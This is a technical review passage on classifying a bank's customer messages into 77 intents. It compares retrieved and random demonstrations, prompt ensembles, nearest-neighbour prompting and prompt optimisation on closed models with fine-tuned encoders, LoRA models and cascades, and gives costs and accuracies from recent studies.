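The advantage of retrieval shrinks as the prompt grows. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch et al.) compared BM25 with random selection from the full training sets. On Banking-77, the dataset where retrieval helped most, BM25 led by 51.5 points with one demonstration in the prompt and by 4.9 points with 1,500. A single random demonstration has the right label about once in 77 tries, while the closest match usually has it. With 1,500 random demonstrations, the prompt contains about 19 per intent and probably some close matches. BM25 also runs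 out of messages that share words with the new one, and the program then fills the remaining places at random. In the longest prompts tested, random selection trailed BM25 by at most 5 points on any of the five datasets.

That comparison holds the number of demonstrations fixed. Retrieval looks better in the comparison more useful to a bank, between a short prompt of retrieved examples and a long prompt of random ones. On Banking-77, Llama-2-7B with its original 4,096-token window reached 93.2% with retrieved examples, while the variant with an 80,000-token window reached 88.1% with random ones. The short retrieved prompt also led on the three other datasets with fewer than 100 classes, but only by 1 to 2.5 points, and a test on 250 messages is too small to confirm margins of that size. On Clinic-150, the long random prompt led by 1.7 points.

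The 93.2% is close to the 93.7% that BERT reached after tuning on the same 10,000 messages, although BERT's score comes from the full test set. With retrieval, a prompted model can draw on all of a bank's labels, and on this dataset it does about as well as a small tuned classifier. Training every weight of Llama-2 on far more examples than a prompt holds still gave the best results on most of the datasets, so retrieval does not fully make up for tuning.

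The order of the retrieved examples may matter. Milios and colleagues got the best results with the closest match last, next to the new message. When they reversed the order, OPT 13B lost 12 points on Banking-77 and Llama 65B lost 2.6. Bertsch and colleagues shuffled their retrieved examples and found no significant change on any dataset. The studies used different models and retrieval methods, so the question remains open, but putting the closest match last takes no extra effort.

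Retrieval loses the caching discount because the demonstrations change with every message. On GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 retrieved demonstrations cost as much as 1,500 cached random ones, though judging by the Banking-77 figures, the 75 are probably better value. With loan files, 75 examples would take 150,000 tokens at full price, about $1.20 a file, so the organisation may be able to afford only a few. A compromise is to start the prompt with a fixed part, such as instructions, class definitions and one or two examples of each class, and put the retrieved examples after it, so that the provider can still cache the fixed part.

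### Splitting the examples over several prompts

An ensemble of prompts uses the whole labelled set for each new message without putting it all in one prompt. The bank divides the set into groups, makes one prompt from each group, sends the new message with every prompt, and combines the answers. DP-ICL, the privacy method that uses about 100 prompts, works this way and adds noise to the votes.

*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, describes majority voting, averaging the probabilities, and averaging them with weights learned from training data. *Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-context Learning* (2023) found that ensembles can beat a single prompt with all the examples across seven language tasks. *Submodular Context Partitioning and Compression for In-Context Learning* (2025) repeated that method on Mistral-7B and compared three rules. If P_g(y)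 is the probability that prompt g gives to label y, the rules choose the label with

- the highest average, (1/G) · Σ_g P_g(y)
- the highest product, Π_g P_g(y)
- the highest single value, max_g P_g(y)

The rules can give different answers. Suppose three prompts give card_arrival probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and card_delivery_estimate the remainder. Voting and averaging both choose card_arrival. Multiplying gives 0.0081 for card_arrival and 0.0099 for card_delivery_estimate, so the one confident prompt outweighs the other two. Taking the highest single value also gives card_delivery_estimate. The right rule depends on why the third prompt's answer differs. If only that prompt contains a message almost identical to the new one, the bank should favour its answer, and voting ignores that information.

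Ensembles are weaker when the model works by looking up similar examples, because most groups will contain no close match and their predictions will rest on weaker evidence. The grouping therefore matters, and in the 2025 study an algorithm that chose the groups did better than random or uniform division under all three rules, with substantial gains on question sorting (TREC) and five-level sentiment. Very small groups work badly. *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention* (2023) reports that an ensemble of prompts with one example each soon stops improving as examples are added.

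*kNN Prompting* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested an ensemble with 128 labelled examples per class, far more than its models' 1,024-token prompts could hold. Over ten text classification tasks and six model sizes, the ensemble raised average accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.3 points over a single prompt. It took 16 calls per query on a task where each prompt held eight examples per class. With current context windows, the bank would need far fewer prompts. It could cache them all, because they do not change between messages, but it would pay for the new message and any reasoning once per prompt. For Banking-77, two prompts of 5,000 messages each would also stay under OpenAI's threshold for long-prompt surcharges.

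### Using the model's outputs as a lookup table

Xu and colleagues introduced nearest-neighbour prompting, which uses the labelled messages as reference points and keeps most of them out of the prompt.

1. The bank sets aside a few labelled messages as demonstrations. The rest are anchors.
2. It sends each anchor to the model once, after the same fixed demonstrations, as though it were a new message. It ignores the answer and stores the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary as the next token, together with the label that staff gave the anchor.
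3. A new message goes through the same prompt, and the bank again collects the probabilities of all tokens.
4. The bank finds the anchors whose stored probabilities are closest to those of the new message and takes the commonest label among them. Xu and colleagues used the three closest.

The distance between the new message's probabilities p and those stored for anchor i, kᵢ, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

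D(p ‖ kᵢ) = Σ_v p(v) log (p(v) / kᵢ(v))

summed over all tokens v. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they diverge.

The method can correct mistakes that the model makes consistently. In one of the ten tasks, sorting encyclopedia abstracts by subject, the model tended to label novelists "book" because their abstracts mention books. Other abstracts about novelists produce similar probabilities, including the same mistake, but staff have labelled them "artist", so the nearest anchors have the right label.

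The table gives average accuracy over the ten tasks with 128 examples per class. The smallest model is GPT-2 Large, and the other two are OPT models from 2022.

| Model weights | One prompt (%) | Ensemble (%) | Nearest-neighbour prompting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 62.8 | 63.7 | 79.7 |
| 6 billion | 77.2 | 78.5 | 82.7 |
| 30 billion | 80.2 | 82.5 | 85.4 |

Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on the same examples gave 81.9%, which was 19 points above ordinary prompting of that model and 2 points above nearest-neighbour prompting. Fine-tuned BERT Large reached 82.3%, and nearest-neighbour prompting beat that on models with at least 6 billion weights. These are weak models with tiny context windows, though, and the single prompts held between 1 and 32 examples per class. A current model with 1,500 demonstrations starts from a much higher score and has less to gain. Xu and colleagues expect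 fine-tuning a large model to remain better where enough computing power is available.

In the same tests, choosing demonstrations by retrieval performed far worse than nearest-neighbour prompting. A 1,024-token prompt on a 1.5-billion-weight model leaves little room for retrieval to help, so this result does not necessarily contradict the strong retrieval results on Llama. Nearest-neighbour prompting remains attractive for organisations with long documents, because each anchor passes through the model only once and later prompts stay short.

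Step 2 is the obstacle because it requires the probability of every token. When Xu and colleagues kept only the probabilities of the label words, average accuracy on six tasks with 32 examples per class fell from 79.6% to 72.4%. Accuracy on TREC fell by 14 points.

### Turning labelled data into written rules

Automatic prompt optimisation uses labelled data to improve the instructions. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. A model classifies half of the labelled examples with an initial prompt. A program collects the mistakes and sends them with the current prompt to a second model, which proposes revised versions. The program tries these on the other half of the examples, keeps the best and repeats, up to three times. After the last round, it scores the final prompt on separate test data.

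The invented rule puts messages about a missing card under card_delivery_estimate for the first ten working days. If the optimiser is given five misclassified messages from customers who have waited four to eight days, it may propose the sentence "Use card_arrival only after a wait of about two weeks". That is close to the rule, and it takes 15 tokens instead of several hundred examples. Staff can read it and correct "two weeks" to "ten working days".

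Other optimisers search more widely. *p1* (2026) groups them into those that evolve a population of prompts, those that revise a prompt using written criticism, and those that train a separate prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning. It notes that many of them need no access to the answering model's weights. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025) uses MIPROv2, an optimiser in the DSPy toolkit that searches for the combination of instructions and demonstrations that scores highest on validation data.

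The gains vary widely, and small ones are hard to trust. *LatentPrompt* (Bystroński, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) raised accuracy on the sentiment of financial news by about 3 points in one round. The 2026 procedure used as few as 100 labelled examples, which leaves 50 for choosing among the revised prompts. At 85% accuracy, the standard error on 50 examples is 5 points, so the chosen prompt may have scored best by chance. A bank with 10,000 labels can reduce this risk by setting aside 1,000 for validation.

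### Prompt optimisation against fine-tuning

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, made the most direct comparison between prompt optimisation on a closed model and fine-tuning on the same labels. They replaced the specially built classifier or ranker in each of 24 research papers with Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe. Jev is a typed decision model, which takes a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option.

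Jev, given a question written from each paper's definitions and no labelled examples, matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on only 4 of the 38 where the published method was trained on the paper's labels. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute more than half of the shortfalls to conventions that can't be inferred from the label names. In one dataset of hateful posts, annotators also used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150.

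The search then received 500 labelled examples plus a validation set of 376 to 1,000 examples. The search differs from ordinary prompt optimisation in how it evaluates a question.

1. A language model writes several versions of the question from the task definition.
2. Jev answers each version for 400 of the labelled texts. For each version, the program fits a logistic regression that predicts the human label from Jev's probabilities, and scores the version by how well that regression predicts texts left out of the fitting.
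3. A language model sees the four best versions and eight of the worst mistakes, and proposes 20 new versions. This happens four times. New versions may ask something quite different, or show Jev eight labelled examples similar to the text.
4. The program tries combinations of the best questions on the validation set and keeps one only if it gains at least a point.

The regression lets the search use questions whose answers are not labels. For the bank, the answer to "Has the customer waited more than ten working days?" separates card_arrival from card_delivery_estimate, even though the question is not itself an intent.

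Šuppa and Kopčan measured how much of the gap between the plain prompt and the published method each approach closed. On a task about the stance of social media posts, for example, the plain prompt scored 60.7, the optimised questions 77.0 and the published method 81.2, so optimising the questions closed about 80% of the gap. The table gives medians over 13 tasks. The encoders are RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

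| Classifier | Share of the gap closed (%) | Tasks on which it matched the published method | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, corrected for bias towards some classes | 23 | 0 of 13 | $0.04 |
| Jev, optimised questions | 72 | 3 of 13 | $1.66 |
| Encoder, fine-tuned on the same labels | 59 | 3 of 13 | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tuned with LoRA on the same labels | 97 | 6 of 13 | 1.03 GPU-hours |

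Optimised questions on a closed model did about as well as a small tuned model, and LoRA on a larger open model did better than both, beating the optimised questions by an average of 3.7 points. The search took 11 minutes and did not require the user to have a graphics processor. The 72% median is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 41% to 97%. Eight of the tasks, including their test data, were also used to develop the search, which biases the result in its favour. But on five further tasks, chosen by a fixed rule after the search was final, the median was again 72%.

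Written rules explain only a small part of the gain. When Šuppa and Kopčan added just the sentences that state a labelling convention from the optimised questions to the plain ones, scores rose by 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the full set of optimised questions. Much of the benefit seems to come from the way the search uses Jev's probabilities. GEPA, a published optimiser, judges a prompt by the label the model picks. Across the eight development tasks, it closed a median of 35% of the gap when it rewrote the text of the prompt, and a median of 40% when it could restructure the whole procedure. A version of GEPA that added demonstrations and fitted a correction to the probabilities before scoring closed 66%.

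For a bank whose chosen model returns only text, 35–40% is therefore the safer expectation. The bank's 77 intents are also more than the search was tried on, since the five later tasks had at most 40 classes. Large label sets were hard for Jev even when the prompt included names and descriptions, and it fell short on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels.

### Which closed services return probabilities

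| Method | Probabilities it needs |
|---|---|
| Retrieval of demonstrations | None |
| Several prompts, majority vote | None |
| Several prompts, averaging, multiplying or taking the most confident | One for each label |
| Nearest-neighbour prompting | One for each token in the vocabulary |
| Rewriting instructions and judging them by the label chosen | None |
| Optimised questions with a logistic regression | One for each option |

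Closed services used to return some token probabilities, but their newest general models mostly do not. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread in OpenAI's developer forum, shows a working request to GPT-4.1 nano for the 20 most likely tokens. Twenty are too few for nearest-neighbour prompting and may miss some of the bank's 77 intents. OpenAI's GPT-5 models return an error message that reasoning models do not support the feature, according to another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. A developer in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got probabilities for class labels from those two models by switching reasoning off, but the probabilities disappeared when the developer also forced answers into a fixed format. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

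Google's Gemini 3 models no longer return log probabilities either, and this is intended, according to the reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's interface for requests written for OpenAI's service ignores the fields that request them, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

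Typed decision services now partly fill this gap. OpenAI made its Decisions interface generally available on 22 October 2026, with GPT-6 Luna as the model and a discount for shared input that the customer caches. It returns a probability for each option, which is enough to average across several prompts or fit a regression. Jev rounds probabilities to two decimals, so if one prompt in an ensemble gives the right label 0.00, multiplying the probabilities rules that label out regardless of the other prompts. Averaging avoids this. Nearest-neighbour prompting could use the 77 option probabilities as its stored values, though that would resemble the weaker variant that kept only the label words.

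The bank therefore has to choose between a stronger general model and a model that returns probabilities. With GPT-6.2 Astra or a current Claude, it can use retrieval, majority votes and rewritten instructions. With GPT-6 Luna's decisions, it can also use the methods that did best in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, but Luna closed only 43% of its gap when it answered the questions that the search had written for Jev. A search run on Luna itself might do better, and the bank can test this on its own messages for a few dollars a run.

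## Tuning a smaller open model instead

A bank that runs an open model on its own machines can train it on all ten thousand labelled messages, regardless of what the provider of its preferred closed model allows, but it gives up the stronger closed model. The cross-model gap measures the net effect on accuracy and is positive when the tuned model is more accurate.

Šuppa and Kopčan's test was fairly even because both sides drew on the same labels. Several other recent comparisons are much less even because they train the open model on thousands of examples and put only a handful, or none, in the closed model's prompt.

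### Four uneven comparisons

The open model in these studies is often an encoder such as BERT. An encoder reads a whole text at once and, with a classification head, returns a score for every class without generating text. Most encoders have about a hundred million weights, so they can run on an ordinary processor.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three encoders tuned on four public datasets with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The datasets cover film reviews (IMDB), phrases from film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and encyclopedia abstracts in 14 categories (DBPedia). The encoders trained on 25,000 to 560,000 examples, while the closed models got either no examples or one per class (2 to 14 in total).

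*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) sorts reports of terrorist incidents into nine attack types. Meher tuned ModernBERT, a recent encoder, on 170,623 incidents from before 2017 and tested it on 2,000 later ones. He gave Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of the nine types but no examples. An incident can have several types, and an answer counts as correct only if it gets all of them right.

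In *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026), models must decide whether a user's question to a chatbot is so ambiguous that the chatbot should ask what the user means. The researchers tuned three open models with LoRA on 3,509 examples. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol written rules, and the paper's description of that prompt mentions no labelled examples.

Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, sorted survey responses at Walmart into 16 topics. They tuned RoBERTa on 21,000 responses and gave GPT-3.5 between one and nine examples, chosen at random from responses of one or two sentences. They do not state whether that number is per topic, but it probably is, because raising it by one added about 370 tokens to the prompt, which fits 16 short responses much better than one. The longest prompt would then have held 144 examples.

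The table gives the best closed-model result for each task. Scores are macro-F1 in the first four rows, accuracy in the next two and F1 in the last.

| Task | Tuned open model | Examples for tuning | Score (%) | Best closed model | Demonstrations in its prompt | Score (%) | Cross-model gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 25,000 | 94.84 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 96.48 | −1.64 |
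| Film-review phrases | BERT | 47,144 | 94.42 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 94.41 | +0.01 |
| News topics | RoBERTa | 120,000 | 94.63 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 91.35 | +3.28 |
| Encyclopedia abstracts | BERT | 560,000 | 99.40 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 98.83 | +0.57 |
| Attack types | ModernBERT | 170,623 | 75.80 | Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 65.85 | +9.95 |
| Ambiguous questions | Granite-4.1-3B | 3,509 | 96.6 | GPT-4o | None mentioned | 79.4 | +17.2 |
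| Survey responses | RoBERTa | 21,000 | 96 | GPT-3.5 | Up to 9, probably per topic | 83 | +13 |

On ambiguous questions, even the weakest of the three tuned models, GPT-OSS-20B, reached 90.1%, 10.7 points above GPT-4o. On incidents, ConfliBERT, an encoder that other researchers had trained on texts about conflict, reached 79.70%, but few organisations will find a ready-made model for their own subject.

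The gap is small or negative on the sentiment and encyclopedia-abstract tasks, where the labels have their ordinary meanings. It is at least 10 points on the three tasks whose labels someone had to define. A closed model also has the most to learn from demonstrations on those three tasks.

### What a fuller prompt might change

Suppose a study measures a gap of G with k demonstrations in the closed model's prompt. With a full prompt of n demonstrations, the gap would be

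G_full = G − [A_closed(n) − A_closed(k)]

where A_closed is the closed model's accuracy. The four studies do not measure the term in brackets for prompts with many hundreds of demonstrations, so they cannot show what a full prompt would achieve. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests, the equivalent term was 36.8 points for an open Llama model that went from 10 demonstrations to 1,000. It can also be negative. One example per class lowered Claude's score on news topics by 0.8 points, although it raised GPT-4o's by 1.7.

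The prompt had room for many more examples. Each news example took about 60 tokens, so GPT-4o's 128,000-token window would have held about 2,000 of them, or 500 per class. A customer can try a longer prompt and return to the short one if it does worse on held-out labels, so the measured gap is roughly the most by which a well-prompted version of the same closed model should trail that tuned model.

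The errors in these studies suggest that demonstrations would help. In Meher's test, Gemini 3 Flash matched the tuned models on bombings, with an F1 of 0.95, but scored 0.07 on "Unknown", the label for incidents without the features of any other type. ModernBERT, tuned on thousands of such incidents, scored 0.61. About 11% of incidents in the full test set are labeled "Unknown", and ModernBERT finds 57% of them. If Gemini finds almost none, this class accounts for about 6 of the 10 points between the two models. A sentence on when the database's coders choose "Unknown", with a few examples, might recover much of that difference. Meher agrees that examples would probably help, but argues that weeks of work on prompts could take as much effort as tuning.

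The closed models differed in which questions they treated as ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 93% of the ambiguous questions but recognized only 48% of the clear questions that look ambiguous. GPT-4o caught only 48% of the ambiguous questions but recognized 92% of these clear ones. One such clear question is "Which one has the best battery life?" after a conversation about several products. The annotators counted it as clear because the user wants a comparison of all of them. Written rules did not make the two models match the annotators' judgments, but demonstrations of both ambiguous questions and clear ones that look ambiguous might.

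The Walmart errors look similar. Mathur and colleagues examined 100 responses that RoBERTa got right and GPT-3.5 got wrong. In 42, GPT-3.5 had picked too general a topic. In 35, it lacked information about Walmart's own scheme, so it filed a response like "Snack" under "No Complaint" when the company files it under "Benefits".

### When the closed model can draw on all the labels

*Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022), a survey that now covers work up to May 2026, includes an older result that shows how much the choice of demonstrations can matter. The table gives accuracy on two sets of Reuters news stories, R8 and R52, and on short film reviews.

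| Method | R8 (8 classes) | R52 (52 classes) | Film reviews (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on weighted word counts | 97.49 | 94.70 | 76.36 |
| GPT-3.5, 16 random demonstrations | 91.58 | 91.56 | 89.15 |
| GPT-3.5, 16 retrieved demonstrations, with reasoning and voting | 98.78 | 96.95 | 92.39 |
| DeBERTa, tuned on the full training set | 98.30 | 97.10 | 89.98 |

(The survey describes the 16 as per class. For R52 that would be 832 stories, or about 100,000 words, far more than GPT-3.5 could take in, so 16 is probably the total.)

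With 16 random examples, GPT-3.5 scored 5 to 7 points below the tuned encoder on the news stories. It matched the encoder when the 16 examples were retrieved from the whole training set, the prompt asked for clues and reasoning before the label, and the label was chosen by a vote over several runs. Retrieval alone closed more than half of the gap.

Scherp and colleagues object that the search program relies on a tuned encoder, which the organisation could use as the classifier instead. But they describe that encoder as trained on a general language task, not on the news labels, so an organisation could download a similar one and use it without tuning. A better objection is that these datasets have been public for many years, so GPT-3.5 may have been trained on them.

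The survey also reports that Pecher and colleagues found 100 labelled examples per class were enough for tuned models to beat in-context learning on some tasks with a single label per text. Banking-77 has about 130 per intent on average. But a class can have more examples than that and still be classified poorly: ModernBERT had 613 hijackings to learn from, and its F1 on them was only 0.37. Because it did badly on rare types, its macro-F1 over all nine types was 0.580, slightly below the 0.602 that Gemini 3 Flash reached without examples. An organisation that cares about its rare classes could reasonably prefer the closed model on this task, even though it is 10 points less accurate overall.

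### Tests that favour one side

Some of the tuned models' measured lead probably comes from how researchers built the tests. In the SST-2 comparison, the training, validation and test sets together hold 67,349 phrases, the same number as the dataset's official training set. Many phrases in that official set are fragments of the same sentences, so a random split can put one fragment in training and an overlapping one in the test.

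The ambiguous questions have a similar weakness. The researchers had Mistral Large 3, a strong open model, write questions that were meant to be ambiguous, and annotators then moved the ones they found clear into a "hard" group. That group therefore consists largely of questions that had already misled a prompted model. Two annotators who relabelled 20 of them disagreed on 4, yet the tuned Granite model got 96% of the group right. It may have learned patterns specific to this dataset as well as the general skill. When the conversation came with retrieved documents, the tuned model made no errors. In that setting, the clear questions were part of the original conversations, while the ambiguous ones were written by annotators and attached to existing conversations by the researchers, so a tuned model could learn to detect which questions had been added.

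Careless tuning, on the other hand, can make encoders look worse than they are. Scherp and colleagues collected published results for BERT and found that accuracy on the same dataset differed by up to 13 points between papers, which they attribute to choices such as the learning rate. A bank that tries tuning once and gets a poor score has therefore learned little about what tuning can do. The bank should first try the linear classifier in the table above, which takes minutes to train and beat GPT-3.5 given random demonstrations on both sets of news stories.

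### What the open route costs

A tuned encoder costs very little to run. Valdes Gonzalez deployed his on a cloud service with two virtual processors and no graphics processor, and estimated the cost by multiplying processing time by the price of the processors and memory. For the closed models, he multiplied the number of tokens by the January 2026 price per token.

| Task | Best encoder, cost per million texts (US$) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples (US$) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one example per class (US$) |
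|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32.98 | 1,174.95 | 2,120.01 |
| Film-review phrases | 7.79 | 326.67 | 599.67 |
| News topics | 10.00 | 440.58 | 1,271.58 |
| Encyclopedia abstracts | 10.77 | 751.89 | 2,701.89 |

These prices overstate the cost difference a bank would face in December 2026. GPT-6 Luna with 500 cached demonstrations would sort a million bank messages for about $145. That is still several times the cost of an encoder on short texts, but a difference of about $100 per million messages is unlikely to affect the bank's choice.

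Valdes Gonzalez ranks the models by a formula that combines score, cost and median response time:

U = (F1 / cost) · exp(−time / τ)

where τ sets how much delay the user tolerates. Dividing by cost lets cost decide almost everything, because scores differ by a few points and costs by a factor of a hundred. On film reviews, the formula ranks DistilBERT, the smallest encoder, first and Claude last, although DistilBERT makes about twice as many errors.

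The cost per avoided error is a more useful figure. On film reviews, Claude without examples costs about $1,142 more per million texts than RoBERTa and makes about 16,100 fewer errors, or 7 cents per avoided error. If a misfiled message takes the bank a minute of staff time, the closed model is cheaper on that task. On news topics, Claude costs more and makes more errors.

The estimates leave out training, which was cheap. One pass through the data took between 2 and 53 minutes on a single graphics processor, and the first pass gave the best model every time. Meher puts the cost of tuning ModernBERT at $5 to $15. The tuned model is a 700-megabyte file that no provider can retire, and it classified 37,709 incidents on a laptop in five and a half minutes.

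Labels are the larger expense for an organisation that does not have them yet. Mathur and colleagues estimate that annotation for their RoBERTa model cost about $11,000. GPT-3.5 without examples cost $16 per 10,000 responses, so the same money would have paid for classifying almost 7 million responses. The case for tuning at Walmart therefore depended on accuracy. The bank already has its labels, so it has already paid for annotation whichever route it chooses.

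### Sending the hard cases to the closed model

An organisation can also use both models. The tuned classifier gives a probability for each class. If the highest probability is above a threshold, a program accepts the classifier's answer, and otherwise it sends the input to the closed model. The tuned model should come first because it is cheap and most of the newest general closed models don't return probabilities.

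If a share s of the texts goes to the closed model, then

accuracy = (1 − s) · a_sure + s · a_closed

cost per text = c_tuned + s · c_closed

where a_sure is the tuned model's accuracy on the texts it keeps and a_closed is the closed model's accuracy on the texts it receives. Compared with the tuned model alone, accuracy changes by s · (a_closed − a_unsure), where a_unsure is the tuned model's accuracy on the texts it passes on. The closed model can be weaker overall and still help, as long as it does better on those texts.

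Mathur and colleagues' version sent responses to GPT-3.5 when RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5. F1 rose from 96% to 97.5%, at 4.4% of the inference cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything, not counting the cost of the labels. If the cost share equals the share of responses passed on, GPT-3.5 handled about 440 of the 10,000 and corrected a net of roughly 150. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so a current closed model would probably correct more. Some of the study's cost estimates date from 2023.

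Suppose a tuned classifier labels 93% of the bank's messages correctly, but only 60% of the tenth it is least sure about. If GPT-6.2 Astra with 500 cached demonstrations labels 80% of that tenth correctly, sending it those messages raises overall accuracy to 95%. For a million messages, that means 20,000 fewer errors for about $610, a tenth of the cost of sending Astra everything. The bank could even afford 75 demonstrations retrieved separately for each of these 100,000 messages, at about $1,600 in all.

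Many of the uncertain messages, however, will lie on a boundary that the bank itself invented, where a closed model without the bank's definitions or examples would have little basis for choosing a label either. If it got only 55% of them right, the combined system would be less accurate than the tuned classifier alone. The threshold also works only if the classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and a model that has fitted every training example perfectly may be confident in its errors. The bank can check both the closed model's accuracy and the classifier's confidence on a few thousand held-out labelled messages. If the bank is strictly banned from sending data out, the uncertain messages would have to go to staff or to a larger open model.

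### Training an open model to use long prompts

A tuned classifier has the label scheme in its weights, so the bank has to retrain it to add an intent. In-context fine-tuning avoids this by training a model on prompts that contain demonstrations from many tasks, so that it gets better at using demonstrations in general. The user then gives it a new task through the prompt alone.

He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Fine-tune Once*, extend this to many-shot prompts. Their Google-led team used 43 datasets, about 30 of them for training and the rest for testing, and trained Mistral 7B with LoRA on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. A prompt is a sequence of inputs and labels x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁, …, x_n, y_n. The obvious objective trains the model to predict only the last label:

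L_last = −log P(y_n | x₀, y₀, …, x_{n−1}, y_{n−1}, x_n)

This is wasteful, because the model has to process perhaps a thousand demonstrations to learn from one answer. Their "mask all targets" objective counts every label in the sequence:

L_all = −Σ_{k=0}^{n} log P(y_k | x₀, y₀, …, x_{k−1}, y_{k−1}, x_k)

The model reads from left to right, so it predicts each label from only the demonstrations before it. The first label trains it to work without demonstrations, the next few train few-shot use, and the later ones train many-shot use. One pass through the prompt replaces n + 1 separate training examples.

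The reported gains over training on five demonstrations per prompt are 1.3% in classification and 4.2% in multi-label classification, where a text can have several labels. The next table shows the best accuracy on two tasks that were not in the shared training data. In every row but the last, the model also gets demonstrations of the new task at test time.

| Training of Mistral 7B | Banking-77 (%) | Clinic-150 (%) |
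|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 90.8 |
| Many other tasks, no demonstrations | 84.0 | 88.6 |
| Many other tasks, 5 demonstrations per prompt | 87.2 | 96.1 |
| Many other tasks, prompts full of demonstrations | 89.8 | 97.5 |
| The task itself | 91.2 | 97.8 |

On Banking-77, most of the improvement comes from training on other tasks, even without demonstrations. Part of this gain may come from the model learning to answer with a valid label. The long-window Llama, which could only answer with valid labels, reached 88.1% without training on other tasks. Many-shot training adds 2.6 points over few-shot training and leaves the model 1.4 points behind one tuned on Banking-77 itself.

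The method suits an organisation with many tasks. He and colleagues estimate that the shared training takes 70 hours and that tuning a model for a single task takes one, so the shared training saves time only when there are more than about 70 tasks. A bank with one classifier should tune for that task directly. The shared training also needs suitable data. When the researchers removed all classification datasets from it, the trained model did worse than the untrained one with fewer than 200 demonstrations, and much better with more.

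How developers choose training demonstrations also matters. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tuned four open models on prompts with up to five demonstrations for translation, database queries and parsing spoken-style commands. They compared three ways of choosing the demonstrations and measured accuracy separately for inputs with and without a close match in the prompt.

Models trained with random demonstrations hardly benefited when the prompt included a very similar example, and in those cases they did worse than models tuned without any demonstrations. Models trained with the most similar demonstrations used close matches well, but they were often weaker when there was none, and more likely to copy an answer from the prompt whether or not it fit. A bank classifier that copies answers this way might give a customer who has waited six days the label of someone who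 has waited two weeks, because the two messages share most of their words.

Malu and colleagues' remedy is to mix the training prompts. Some contain random demonstrations, some the most similar ones, and some one similar demonstration among random ones. A few also include a paraphrase of the input with its correct answer. Models trained this way were among the best at every level of similarity. The study did not test classification or long prompts. A prompt with a thousand bank messages already contains both close and distant examples, so many-shot training may provide the contrast without special selection. A developer who trains a model for use with 20 retrieved demonstrations has more reason to mix the prompts deliberately, and should test messages with a close labelled match separately from those without one.
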